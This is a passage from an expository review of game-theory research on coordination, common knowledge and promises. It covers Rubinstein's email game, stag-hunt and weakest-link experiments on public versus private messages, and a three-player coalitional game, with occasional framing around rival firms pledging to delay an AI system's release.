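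The argument depends on Joanna playing safe when she receives no message, which she does because she thinks conditions are probably bad. If good conditions were so common that she would attribute the silence to a lost message, the argument would fail at its first step. With one message in ten lost, this would require a prior chance of good conditions above about 95 per cent.

Coordination also fails because the exchange has no known last message. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends one message and Joanna's cannot reply. Lizzi learns nothing from the silence, so she still believes that her message arrived with probability 1 − e. If Joanna takes the risk whenever she gets the message, it is worthwhile for Lizzi to take it too as long as e is below one third. Both playing safe would still be an equilibrium, but not the only one. Replies should reassure Lizzi, but they make coordination harder because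 she expects one and, when none comes, thinks it less likely that her message arrived.

More meetings don't necessarily solve the problem when there are more than two players. *Faulty Communication* found that the result holds with more realistic message timing, and for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. Five firms that met three at a time might therefore face the same problem as the generals, even if everyone at each meeting heard everything said there.

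### How close to common knowledge is close enough

Dozens of levels of knowledge don't help Lizzi and Joanna at all, even though they seem very close to common knowledge. In 1989, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different way to measure closeness to common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least p that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. Common 1-belief is essentially common knowledge. When p is somewhat lower, the chain still has infinitely many levels, but each person may have a little doubt at every level.

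Monderer and Samet found a way to identify common p-belief without checking infinitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs. If everyone assigns probability at least p to both an event and the fact whenever that event happens, then the fact is common p-belief when the event happens.

Suppose a trade newspaper prints a notice only when conditions are good, and each of two firms has a 95 per cent chance of reading it, independently of the other. When both have read it, each knows that conditions are good and thinks it 95 per cent likely that the other has read it too. The event that both have read it passes the test, so good conditions are then common 95-per-cent belief. With Lizzi and Joanna's payoffs, a firm that has read the notice and expects the other to act on it if it has read it too gets an average of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 from the risky action.

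The firms can coordinate, unlike Lizzi and Joanna, even though neither firm knows that the other has seen the notice. By the usual count, the firms have fewer levels of knowledge than Lizzi and Joanna have after a hundred messages. But for any p of one half or more, it never becomes common p-belief between Lizzi and Joanna that conditions are good, however many messages they exchange. Each thinks the other is probably one step back in the chain. At that step, the other would think the same about her, and so on back to a Joanna who has heard nothing. Monderer and Samet showed that common p-belief with p close to 1 allows players to do almost as well as they would with common knowledge.

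Two private letters can coordinate players as well as a newspaper can. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of one player informing the other. The players can then coordinate on the risky action if messages fail rarely enough, with the threshold depending on the payoffs. For the payoffs here, a failure rate below one third is enough if the mediator's two letters fail independently. Private messages therefore prevent coordination in Rubinstein's game only because they form a chain of confirmations. A public pledge avoids this chain because everyone receives it from the same source and nobody waits for an answer.

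### Rational players who doubt each other's rationality

Common p-belief explains why Rubinstein's players fail to coordinate, but real people in their position often succeed. Lederman cites several experiments on closely related games in which first-time players often take the risk after only a few messages. He doesn't think they are making a mistake. A general who had sent his messenger across the valley seventeen times and still stayed in camp would find it hard to justify his decision.

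Lederman argues that the theory demands too much when it requires rational generals to have common belief that they will attack. The requirement follows from two assumptions that look modest: a general attacks only if he believes that the other will, and a general who attacks believes that he himself is attacking. So if both attack, each believes that both are attacking. If the assumptions are commonly believed, each general also believes that the other believes this, and the same step repeats without end. Lederman keeps the assumptions but drops the requirement that they be commonly believed.

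He imagines generals who have never met. Each thinks the other may be a fanatic who would attack whatever the danger to his soldiers, or that the other may suspect him of being one. Both can be sensible, and can even believe each other to be sensible, as long as doubt remains at some higher level of beliefs about beliefs. It can then be rational to attack after finitely many messages.

A numerical example shows how the doubt spreads. Suppose again that one message in ten goes astray. Joanna thinks it 60 per cent likely that Lizzi is a rash player, who takes the risk once she has sent one message, and 40 per cent likely that she is a careful player, who waits until she has sent two. If Joanna has sent one reply, she thinks it 9/19 likely that the reply arrived and that Lizzi has sent a second message. The chance that Lizzi takes the risk is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19, or 15/19. This is above 2/3,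 so Joanna expects to gain 7/19 by taking the risk. A careful Lizzi who thinks that Joanna may reason like this has good grounds to take the risk after sending two messages. Joanna then has good grounds to take it after sending two messages of her own, even if she is certain that Lizzi is careful. The players may therefore coordinate because Lizzi thinks that Joanna may believe her to be rash, even when both are rational and each is certain that the other is.

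The level-k models of the last section work in much the same way. Lederman notes that they are now the most popular explanation of behaviour in these experiments. He treats their success as evidence against common knowledge of rationality, though he officially leaves open which of the theory's common-knowledge assumptions is false.

Lederman's irrational player takes the risk too early, and suspecting the opposite mistake would not help. If Joanna suspected Lizzi of playing safe whatever she heard, Joanna would be less willing to take the risk herself. Lederman's argument shows that private messages can be enough for rational people to coordinate. Whether they are enough in a given case depends on what mistakes people expect from each other, which only evidence about real people can settle.

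### Public rituals

The political scientist Michael Chwe used common knowledge to explain why societies spend so much on public ceremonies. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), he argued that a ceremony passes on a message and also lets everyone present see that the others are receiving it. People will obey a new ruler more readily if they expect others to obey, so a coronation before a large crowd can help even if everybody already knows who the new king is. Chwe gave a similar explanation for gatherings in which people sit in a circle facing each other, since each can see whether the others are paying attention. He thought common knowledge also explains why companies pay so much to advertise during the Super Bowl, America's most-watched sporting event, especially for products that people want more if others buy them.

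Chwe also modelled what happens without a ceremony, when people talk only to their neighbours in a network. *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks* (Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues, 2018) describes his model using a protest. Each person will join only if enough others do, and tells their neighbours how many they need. Anyone who stays at home gets 0. A protester gets 1 if the protest is large enough for them and a penalty if it isn't.

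Suppose four people stand in a square, each can talk only to the people at the two nearest corners, and each is willing to protest if at least three of the four do. Everyone learns that both neighbours are willing, so each knows of three willing people, including themselves. But Anna, one of the four, doesn't know whether the person diagonally opposite her is willing. If that person isn't, each of her neighbours, who can talk to that person, knows of only two willing people, themselves and Anna, and will stay at home. Anna therefore stays at home too, and so do the others, by the same reasoning. Each knows that enough people are willing, but doesn't know whether their neighbours know it. If three of the four could all talk to each other, they would know this and could protest together.

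To test the model, Korkmaz and colleagues recruited 165 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In each trial, a participant could stay out and receive 50 units, or join a group project, which paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing otherwise. Some participants needed one other person to join, and others needed three. The researchers arranged groups of five in a circle, in a star with one person at the centre, or in a network that linked everyone to everyone else. In some treatments, people could send their neighbours a message saying whether they would join.

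Participants joined more often than the model predicted, but messages brought their choices closer to its predictions. This sometimes meant joining less, because the model predicted staying out in some cases. The other four members of each group were computer programs that always followed the model and sent truthful messages, and the participants didn't know this. The experiment therefore shows how individuals respond to messages in a network, but not whether five people would manage to coordinate.

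### The weakest-link game

Most experiments on public advice use a game in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. Everyone does better when the lowest number in the group is higher, but effort above that number is wasted. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, compare the game to getting a plane to depart on time, which depends on the slowest of the fuelling, security, luggage and boarding crews.

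In their experiment, a player who picks x in a group whose lowest number is m earns 6 + m − (x − m) euros. Each player earns 13 euros if everybody picks 7 and 7 euros if everybody picks 1, but a player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns only 1 euro. All seven outcomes in which everyone picks the same number are equilibria, and each is better for everyone than the one below it. The game is therefore a stag hunt with seven levels instead of two.

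With these payoffs, a player who chooses one number higher gains 1 if everyone else goes at least as high and loses 1 if anybody doesn't. The higher number is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will go at least as high is above one half. In a pair, a player must therefore be more than 50 per cent sure of one other person. With nine players who choose independently, each must be about 92 per cent sure of each of the other eight.

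John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the first comprehensive experiment on the game in 1990. In large groups that played repeatedly, the lowest number chosen always fell to 1, the worst equilibrium. Pairs who stayed together learned to coordinate on 7. Pairs whose members got a new partner each round did slightly better than large groups but never settled on any number. All these players had the same financial reasons to want the highest equilibrium, so the differences must come from how far they could rely on each other. Other researchers have since repeated these results many times, so the game is a good test of whether communication can help players coordinate.

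### Advice read aloud and advice on paper

Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2009) had each generation of players leave advice for the next. Groups were large and stayed together. In one condition, every new player could read all the advice from the previous generation and knew that the others could too. In another, someone also read the advice aloud. According to Devetag and colleagues, groups reached the efficient equilibrium only when they heard the advice aloud, and groups with only written advice ended up in the worst equilibrium.

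This is the most striking evidence for public announcements, but it is hard to say what made the difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues called the written condition "almost common knowledge", after Rubinstein's game. Devetag and colleagues object that it already meets the definition of common knowledge. If everyone knows that everyone has the same sheet, then everyone knows that everyone knows what it recommends, and so on. The only remaining doubt is whether the others have read it attentively. Reading it aloud may remove that doubt, or it may just make the advice more forceful. The players also wrote the advice themselves, and many told their successors to choose the safe number, which wouldn't have produced efficiency no matter how public the advice was.

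Chaudhuri and Tirnud Paichayontvijit used a fixed recommendation in 2010, which avoids the problem of changing advice. Groups of five heard or read a recommendation to pick the efficient number, and the written version told them that everyone had the same sheet. When the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, players changed partners too often to build up trust, and neither form of the recommendation produced efficient coordination. Only a larger, publicly announced bonus for coordinating did. Groups that stayed together generally coordinated well without any help.

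Two experiments on pairs suggest that the content of advice matters at least as much as how it reaches people. In 1992 Van Huyck and colleagues publicly recommended choices to pairs in several coordination games. Players didn't find a recommendation credible if it led to an equilibrium that was worse for both, or if it favoured one player when the game treated them alike. In 2006 Lina Bangun and colleagues used a stag hunt, a game in which the better equilibrium is also the riskier one. A recommendation was enough to bring pairs to the better equilibrium even in the "almost common knowledge" condition.

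### A private exchange that beat a public reading

In all these experiments, players knew that the others had the same advice. Devetag and colleagues tested what would happen without that knowledge. Ninety students at LUISS university in Rome played the weakest-link game in pairs for 13 rounds, with a new random partner each round. Nobody received advice in the first three rounds. After that, most participants received advice to pick 7, which explained that both players would earn the maximum if they both did so.

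One group saw the suggestion on their own screens at the start of every round, without learning whether anyone else saw it. Another group also had to click a button to send the suggestion to their current partner, received the same suggestion from that partner, and got a notice that their partner had received theirs. For another group, the experimenter read the suggestion aloud once, before round 4. The researchers expected coordination to improve with each added level of knowledge, and so to be best after the public reading.

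| How people got the advice | Participants | Average choice in round 4 | Both partners chose 7, rounds 4 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 16 | 5.13 | 13.8% |
| On their own screen | 30 | 5.73 | 27.3% |
| Exchanged with their partner | 26 | 6.58 | 52% |
| Read aloud to everyone | 18 | 5.83 | 28.8% |

Any form of advice was better than none. But the public reading did no better than advice on each person's own screen, and the private exchange did much better than either.

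Part of the gap may come from repetition. The public reading happened once, while the private exchange was repeated before every round, each time with the person whose choice mattered. The researchers therefore also looked at round 4 alone, when the announcement was fresh. In that round, 80 per cent of those who had exchanged messages chose 7 (about 21 people out of 26), compared with 60 per cent of those who had heard the announcement (about 11 out of 18). A difference of this size between such small groups could easily arise by chance. The tests show a clear difference across all ten rounds, but they combine many choices by the same people, who also kept meeting each other. The results give good reason to doubt that public readings work better for pairs, but are much weaker evidence that private exchanges work better in general.

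The levels of knowledge were also less distinct than the design intended. Before round 4, participants forecast the average choice in the room. The average forecast was 4.57 without advice and 5.47 among those who saw the advice only on their own screens. Devetag and colleagues infer that these people assumed the others had the same advice. If so, showing the advice privately did little to stop people from treating it as shared.

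Devetag and colleagues suggest that the exchange worked because it felt like a commitment. Someone who receives "pick 7" from a partner may trust the partner to do it, and someone who has sent it may feel that the partner now expects it of them. The participants had to send the message, so it was no evidence of what they intended. If this explanation is right, the result is more remarkable, because even an obligatory message from the other player had more effect than a voluntary-sounding suggestion from the experimenter. But the experiment didn't test the explanation separately, for instance by having the experimenter repeat the announcement before every round.

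### Private, shared and common knowledge

Kyle Thomas and colleagues tested the levels more directly in 2014 by describing hypothetical stag hunts that differed in what the two partners knew about each other's knowledge. Korkmaz and colleagues report that people were most likely to try to cooperate when they had common knowledge, and that they treated it as different in kind from shared knowledge, which stops after a finite number of levels.

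This seems to contradict the results from Rome, where common knowledge did no better than advice on a screen. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Thomas and colleagues told people exactly who knew what, so nobody had to guess whether their partner had the same information. In Rome, people seem to have guessed correctly that their partners did. People in the best-performing group in Rome also had an exchange with their partner before playing, which knowledge about a third party's advice does not provide.

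On this evidence, common knowledge makes coordination easier, but people often coordinate without it. Rubinstein's result poorly predicts what two people will do after a few messages. Between two firms, a private exchange that both confirm may work as well as a public statement, or better. In theory, the case for public statements is stronger in larger groups, because everyone has to rely on everyone else and more private exchanges are needed. But Chaudhuri's two experiments support different conclusions, and none of these studies compares a public announcement with confirmed private messages in a group of more than two.

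The experiments also tested advice more than pledges. Apart from the obligatory messages in Rome and the fixed messages in Korkmaz's networks, the messages came from experimenters or earlier players, who had nothing to gain from deceiving anyone. A firm that announces its own plans may well gain from deceiving its rivals, and they know that.

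## Aumann's stag hunt and experiments on promises of intent

A firm that plans to release its AI system early would like its rival to wait, because it would then have the market to itself for a month. This gives it a reason to announce that it will wait too. Aumann (1990) argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* that this motive makes promises worthless in one kind of stag hunt. Economists have since tested his argument on students. In Manchester, most pairs who promised each other that they would cooperate failed to do so, while in Barcelona nearly everyone kept their promises.

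### Why a hare hunter would promise to hunt stag

Aumann's game is the stag hunt from the first section, with R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. With these payoffs, a hunter should go after the stag only if he thinks his partner is more than 7/8 likely to do the same.

Farrell and Rabin call the two hunters Artemis and Calliope. Suppose Artemis tells Calliope, "I will hunt stag." If she means it, she wants Calliope to believe her, since she gets 9 if Calliope joins her and nothing otherwise. If she plans to hunt hare, she still wants Calliope to believe her, because she gets 8 instead of 7 if Calliope hunts stag and leaves her the hares. So she will make the promise whatever she plans. If Calliope thought before the promise that Artemis was 60 per cent likely to hunt stag, she should still think so afterwards, and hunt hare. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information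 about what the players will do", as Charness (2000) quotes him in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing, because Artemis would want to keep it if she expected Calliope to believe it. But it isn't self-signalling, because she wants Calliope to believe it whether or not it is true. A promise to work hard in the prisoner's dilemma is neither, because the speaker would slack even if her partner believed her, and she wants him to work hard whatever she does.

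In a stag hunt, whether a promise is self-signalling depends on how T, a defector's payoff when the other player cooperates, compares with P, the payoff when both defect. If T is higher, as in Aumann's game, a player who plans to defect wants the other to cooperate and so has a reason to lie. If T and P are equal, a defector doesn't care what the other player does. If P is higher, a defector wants the other player to defect too, and so would rather tell the truth.

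Harsanyi's theory with Selten had favoured payoff dominance, but in 1995 he wrote that further reflection on Aumann's argument had convinced him to select equilibria by risk dominance alone, which in this game means hunting hare.

### Deciding before or after speaking

Farrell had replied in 1988 that much depends on whether Artemis chooses her action before her message. He found Aumann's argument compelling if she does, but thought matters were "rather unclear" if she speaks first.

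If Artemis has already decided to hunt hare, a promise can only raise her payoff from 7 to 8. If she hasn't decided, she has to consider what Calliope will do after hearing the promise. If she is more than 7/8 sure that Calliope will act on it, she does best to keep it. Calliope can follow this reasoning, which gives her some reason to trust the promise. But if Artemis expects Calliope to doubt her, she should hunt hare, and then the doubt is justified. Charness notes that both views are consistent, and which is right for a given pair depends on what the two expect of each other.

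Farrell and Rabin suspected that, in practice, talk would help the hunters coordinate considerably. They compared such talk with an invitation to fix prices. Suppose one of two competing firms proposes that both cut their output, and that each keep it low until the other cheats. If the rival accepts, the firm does best to keep its own output low, provided it cares enough about future profits, so the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that planned to cheat from the first day would make the same proposal, because it would profit from the rival's restraint until the rival noticed. Antitrust law forbids such proposals, though they would be harmless if Aumann's reasoning settled the matter. Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense support the law.

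Crawford objects that Aumann treats the players' expectations as already fixed on one equilibrium, when the difficulty is that they don't know what to expect. Few people would feel certain that their words will have no effect on a listener. The level-k model gives a different prediction. Without messages, a level-1 hunter expects her partner to choose at random, so she expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare. She hunts hare, and so do players at every higher level. If one hunter can speak, a level-1 speaker expects her partner to ignore her, so she hunts hare and says so. A level-2 speaker expects her partner to believe her. She would get 9 by keeping a promise to hunt stag and 8 by breaking it, so she makes the promise and keeps it. Nobody in this model promises stag and hunts hare, because the speakers who plan to hunt hare expect to gain nothing by lying.

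### What a small cost of lying changes

A player who lies in Aumann's game gains only one point. If Artemis minds lying more than she values that point, she will say so when she plans to hunt hare, and her promise to hunt stag becomes self-signalling.

Some hunters can be dishonest without ruining promises for the rest. Suppose again that Calliope starts out 60 per cent sure that Artemis will hunt stag. If every stag hunter promises to hunt stag, and only one hare hunter in five makes the same promise falsely, then after hearing it Calliope should put the chance at

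0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88 per cent,

which is just above 7/8. If half of the hare hunters would lie, the chance is only 75 per cent and she should stay with the hares.

In 1996, the economist Sjaak Hurkens analysed games in which sending a message costs money. According to Charness, Hurkens found that when only one player can send such messages, that player must get her preferred outcome, however small the cost. Charness adds that a slight discomfort at writing something false could replace the monetary cost, in which case Hurkens's model predicts that both players hunt the stag.

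Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, assumed an even weaker dislike of lying. Their players prefer honesty only when lying would gain them nothing. Even so, in symmetric coordination games where both players send messages, only the efficient outcome survives in the long run, as more successful strategies become more common. The paper also extended the approach to games where only one player sends messages.

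Even this weak preference for honesty could matter in a population of hare hunters who ignore everything they hear. Lying gains them nothing, so they all truthfully say "hare". Since nobody says "stag", a player loses nothing by being ready to hunt stag with anyone who does. Once enough players have drifted into this habit, a newcomer who says "stag" and means it earns more than the others. Without the preference for honesty, some hare hunters might say "stag" at random, and the word would not reliably identify players who intend to hunt stag.

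The result is less robust than it looks. Heller (2014), in a comment on *Language, Meaning, and Games*, showed that it depends on a jump in the players' preferences rather than on a small aversion to lying as such. The players will lie for any gain, however small, but always tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. Real people probably weigh a small lie against a small gain, and Heller doubts that the jump belongs in a model of evolution. Experiments can test how much people mind lying and whether others rely on that aversion.

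### When a defector has no reason to lie

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) describes an early test of messages about intentions. In one of the games, joint cooperation paid each player 1,000 points, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing. The safe option paid 800 whatever the other player did. Cooperating therefore paid more on average only if a player was more than 80 per cent sure that the other would cooperate too. Because T and P were equal, a player who chose the safe option had no reason to mislead the other.

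Participants played 22 rounds. In the last 11, pairs reached the efficient outcome in 0 per cent of cases without messages, 53 per cent when one player could announce a choice, and 90 per cent when both could. Charness also obtained the data for the first 11 rounds, in which the rate with one-way messages was 65 per cent, so it fell as people gained experience. Two-way messages may have worked better because a player who makes a promise and hears none in return may be unsure what the other will do.

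### Broken promises in Manchester

Because T and P were equal, this game couldn't test Aumann's argument. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) therefore compared it with a version in which T was 900 and P was 700. The 160 participants at the University of Manchester played ten rounds on computers, with a different anonymous partner each time. In half the sessions, both partners first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", and each saw the other's answer before acting. They were told in the instructions that they didn't have to do what they had announced.

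| | T equal to P | T above P |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements that promised cooperation | 86% | 81% |
| Joint cooperation without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Joint cooperation with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Mutual promises that led to joint cooperation | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |

People promised to cooperate about equally often in both versions, but in the version with T above P they cooperated in only 42 per cent of their choices. Even when two players had promised each other to cooperate, each did so only about half the time. A player could therefore expect about 496 points from keeping the promise and about 799 from breaking it. Clark and colleagues calculated that the best policy against these partners was to always promise cooperation and never cooperate.

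A player may innocently break a promise to cooperate after learning that the partner has announced the safe option. This accounts for three-quarters of the broken promises when T equalled P, but only 26 per cent when T was higher.

Clark and colleagues took these results as support for Aumann, but the results don't fit his argument perfectly. It implies that messages should have no effect, yet they raised the share of cooperative choices from 19 to 42 per cent. The share of pairs in which one player cooperated alone also rose, from 27 to 47 per cent, as some players trusted a promise and others took advantage of them. Average earnings, calculated from these shares, fell slightly from about 649 points a round to 638.

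Clark and colleagues then tried a third version with T at 700 and P at 900. A player who planned to defect now wanted the partner to defect too, so promises were self-signalling. Players mostly did as they said, and mutual promises to cooperate led to joint cooperation in 18 cases out of 25. But only about half of the announcements promised cooperation, and most pairs settled on the safe option. Credible promises were of little use because the better outcome offered so little extra. Announcing and choosing the safe option earned about 880 points on average, while a cooperator could expect only about 840 even after mutual promises.

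### Kept promises in Barcelona

Charness used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, so that R was 90, T was 80 and P was 70. In two further versions, he raised the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 10 or to 50, which lowered the threshold from 7/8 to 6/7 or 2/3. Across all his treatments, 252 people took part at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, and none of them learned who their partner was. In each of ten rounds, one member of every pair filled in a slip of paper that began "I intend to play", and an experimenter passed it to the partner.

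In these games, 95 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, and 94 per cent of those who promised kept their promise. Both players cooperated in 86 per cent of pairs. Without messages, that figure was 13 to 21 per cent, depending on the version, and cooperation declined from round to round.

The threshold made surprisingly little difference. When cooperating alone paid 50, 84 per cent of pairs cooperated, and when it paid 0, 86 per cent did. In the version that matched Aumann's game, trusting a promise was worthwhile only if senders kept at least 87.5 per cent of their promises. They kept 79 of 89, or 88.8 per cent. Listeners trusted the promise 85 times and were right to, but two more broken promises would have made hare the better choice.

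Charness also ran the game with the payoffs from the two earlier experiments, again with a message from only one player. The table lists his treatments.

| Charness's treatment | Senders who promised cooperation | Promises kept | Joint cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt without messages | none | none | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before action | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
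| Payoffs of Clark and colleagues | 100% | 89% | 84% |
| Payoffs of Cooper and colleagues | 83% | 97% | 72% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The few senders who defected by taking the safe option mostly said what Aumann would expect. With Cooper's payoffs, where a defector gains nothing by lying, 20 of the 23 defectors had said they would take the safe option. With Clark's payoffs, where lying can benefit a defector, all 13 had promised to cooperate. But Aumann was wrong about these listeners, who could trust a promise because so few of the people who made one defected.

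### When the sender acts first

To test Farrell's point about timing, Charness had 36 people play the version in which cooperating alone paid 10. Senders now wrote down their action before the message, and everyone knew this. The order shouldn't matter to a perfectly rational player, since a sender who writes the message first can also privately choose an action before writing it.

When senders chose their action before sending the message, most still promised cooperation, but they had chosen it in only 84 of 147 cases. Joint cooperation fell to 38 per cent, from 88 per cent when the message came first in the same game. Results differed widely between the six groups in which people played. Two groups cooperated almost all the time, two nearly always took the safe option, and two remained mixed. In one group, players cooperated after a promise 60 times out of 60, and in another 3 times out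 of 46.

When each group counts as one observation, the results with the decision first differ significantly from those with the message first but not from those with no message. Six groups are too few to show that promises made after the decision are useless, and less cautious tests suggest that they helped a little. Charness thinks that putting the decision first draws attention to the sender's motive for lying. A firm's rivals might react the same way to its pledge to delay a system if they suspect it has already set the release date.

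### A promise in the prisoner's dilemma

To check whether the Barcelona students simply felt bound by what they had written, Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips of paper. Defecting against a cooperator paid 120, and mutual cooperation paid each player 90. Of 90 messages, 71 (79 per cent) promised cooperation. By the counts in his table, senders kept 7 of those promises (10 per cent), although his text gives 12 per cent. Listeners cooperated after only 6 of the 71 promises.

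In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking a promise gained the sender only 30 pesetas if the partner cooperated and 60 if not, about 20 or 40 US cents at the time. If nine senders in ten would lie for that, honesty alone can't explain why 94 per cent of them kept their promises in the stag hunt. Honesty may still have helped, because a hare hunter gained only 10 pesetas from a successful lie. A dislike of lying too weak to matter in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore have made some hare hunters tell the truth. Of the 30 senders who took the safe option in Charness's three stag hunts, 11 had said they would.

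A one-line note from a stranger is also a very limited form of communication. Charness cites a 1977 experiment in which personal conversation made people contribute much more to a common good, though each would have earned more by keeping the money. Farrell and Rabin observe that people playing for moderate stakes often treat the prisoner's dilemma as if it were a coordination game, cooperating as long as they expect the other to. For such people, T is not really greater than R once everything they care about is counted. Charness's students don't seem to have felt this way about a partner they knew only through a written note.

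### Why Manchester and Barcelona differed

Payoffs can't explain the gap. With the same payoffs, 18.5 per cent of pairs cooperated in Manchester and 84 per cent in Barcelona.

Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that a handwritten note may be more credible than words on a screen, and that the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other, but he reaches no firm conclusion. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with Cooper's results, in which two messages worked far better than one, although a second message may help less when both players have a motive to lie.

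The experimenters also formed pairs differently. In Manchester nobody met the same partner twice, whereas in Barcelona people were paired within groups of six, without knowing it, so each had only five possible partners. A few kept or broken promises early on would soon have shaped what the whole group expected. The groups in which senders acted first did drift towards opposite extremes.

Whatever the cause, each group's experience confirmed its expectations. Students who trusted a promise were usually right in Barcelona but wrong about half the time in Manchester. The experiments show that when T is above P, the result depends heavily on whether people come to the game expecting others to keep their word. They can't show that promises work, or fail, in stag hunts generally, because theory allows both patterns in the same game.

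Wider publicity wouldn't have removed this dependence. Only the two partners saw each message, but both knew what each had promised, and this helped them little in Manchester. Reading the promises to the whole room wouldn't have changed a defector's reasons for lying. It might have helped if future partners could have learned who had broken a promise, since players would then have had a reputation to protect, but everyone in these experiments was anonymous.

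Later experiments have had mixed results. In his 2017 review, Crawford cites a 2002 experiment by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich, along with those of Cooper and Charness, as evidence that messages often lead players to hunt the stag. As evidence against this, he cites Clark and colleagues and two 2016 studies, one by Subhasish Dugar and Quazi Shahriar and the other by Tore Ellingsen, Robert Östling and Erik Wengström. Across the experiments, he finds no statistically significant advantage when both players send messages rather than just one.

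Dugar and Shahriar also let people write to each other in their own words, and Crawford reports that this worked much better than choosing between fixed phrases. He imagines a hunter who admits that hunting stag is risky for both of them, explains why she still thinks it is the better choice, and says she hopes her partner will agree. By Aumann's reasoning, this message should work no better than "I will hunt stag", since someone planning to hunt hare could write it too. Crawford knew of no other experiment that had tried free conversation in a stag hunt.

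## A three-player game with public and private messages

When a game has three players instead of two, any two can make a deal without the third hearing about it. In *Whom are you talking with?*, Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2014) studied how this affects promises. They used a game in which all three players do well by cooperating, but any two do better by joining forces against the third.

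Three players, Ada, Ben and Cleo, each choose X or Y. The table gives Ada's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other two.

| Ada's choice | Ben and Cleo both choose X | One chooses X, the other Y | Ben and Cleo both choose Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Y** | 0 | 16 | 4 |

Each player gets 8 if all three choose X, and 4 if all three choose Y. If two choose Y, they get 16 each and the player who chose X gets nothing. If only one chooses Y, nobody gets anything.

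### An agreement that two players can desert

Suppose all three have agreed on X. If Ada alone switches to Y, her payoff falls from 8 to 0, and the same is true for Ben and Cleo, so all-X is a Nash equilibrium. All-Y is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to X alone gets 0 instead of 4, but all-X gives every player twice the payoff.

But if Ada and Ben switch to Y together, each gets 16 instead of 8, and Cleo gets nothing. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it only requires that no player can gain by switching alone.

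Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a stricter test for situations where players can talk freely but can't bind themselves. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group of players can gain by switching together to another deal that would itself hold. A deal holds if no smaller group within it would want to break it.

All-X fails this test. Once Ada and Ben have agreed to desert Cleo, Ada gets 16 by choosing Y as agreed and 0 by going back to X, so she has no reason to double-cross Ben, and he has none to double-cross her. All-Y passes because no single player or pair can gain by leaving it. All three could gain by moving to X together, but that agreement wouldn't last, because two of them would then want to desert the third.

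Aumann proposed an even stricter test in 1959, the strong Nash equilibrium, which rejects an agreement if any group could gain by leaving it, even if the group's own deal would not hold. Neither all-X nor all-Y passes this test. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider it too demanding because it rejects agreements based on deals that the group's members would not keep.

Grandjean and colleagues call their game the coalitional prisoner's dilemma. Ada and Ben do better if both choose Y than if both choose X, whatever Cleo does. If she chooses X, they each get 16 rather than 8, and if she chooses Y, they each get 4 rather than 0. Every pair can reason this way, and if they all do, everyone ends up with 4.

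### Why a private channel undermines a public promise

Coalition-proofness assumes that any group of players can talk among themselves. Grandjean and colleagues worked out what should happen when the rules limit who can talk to whom.

If the players can only make public announcements, Ada and Ben can't arrange to desert Cleo without her hearing. When all three announce X, each wants to keep the promise if the others believe it, so the promises are self-committing. Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt doesn't apply to them. If Ada planned to choose Y, she wouldn't want Ben and Cleo both to believe her promise and choose X, because she would then get nothing. All three should therefore announce X and choose it.

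Now suppose they can only send private messages. If everyone trusted a promise of X, Ada could promise X to Cleo and tell Ben that she will choose Y. Ben should then choose Y, since it gives him more than X whatever Cleo does. He has good reason to believe Ada, because she would gain nothing by persuading him to choose Y if she meant to choose X. Cleo has heard only promises of X, so she chooses X and gets nothing. Ben or Cleo could do the same, so nobody can rely on a promise of X, and all three should choose Y.

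Adding public announcements to the private messages doesn't change this. Ada can promise X in front of everyone and still make her private offer to Ben. Cleo knows this, so Ada's public promise gives her no reason to choose X. On this theory, a public promise of X is credible only if the players can't also communicate privately.

### The experiment in Berlin

In June 2013, 210 people played the game on computers in a Berlin laboratory. Each played eight rounds and never met the same two partners together twice. Some sent no messages, while others were required to send public messages, private messages or both. Those with messages exchanged them four times before each choice, completing the sentence "I intend to choose" with one of the two options. The instructions said that messages didn't limit their choices. All-X was worth €8 to each player, all-Y €4, and a successful betrayal €16 to each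 of the pair, but only one round, picked at random, counted for payment.

| Messages allowed | Participants | Choices of X, all rounds | Groups in which all three chose X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 22% | Almost none |
| Public only | 48 | 65% | 50% in rounds 1 to 3, 63% at the end |
| Private only | 54 | 21% | Almost none |
| Public and private | 54 | 15% | Almost none |

With only public messages, cooperation lasted all eight rounds. After the first round, about 80 per cent of the groups whose members had all promised X in their last exchange then chose it. By the end, more than 80 per cent of groups in each of the other three conditions had all members choosing Y.

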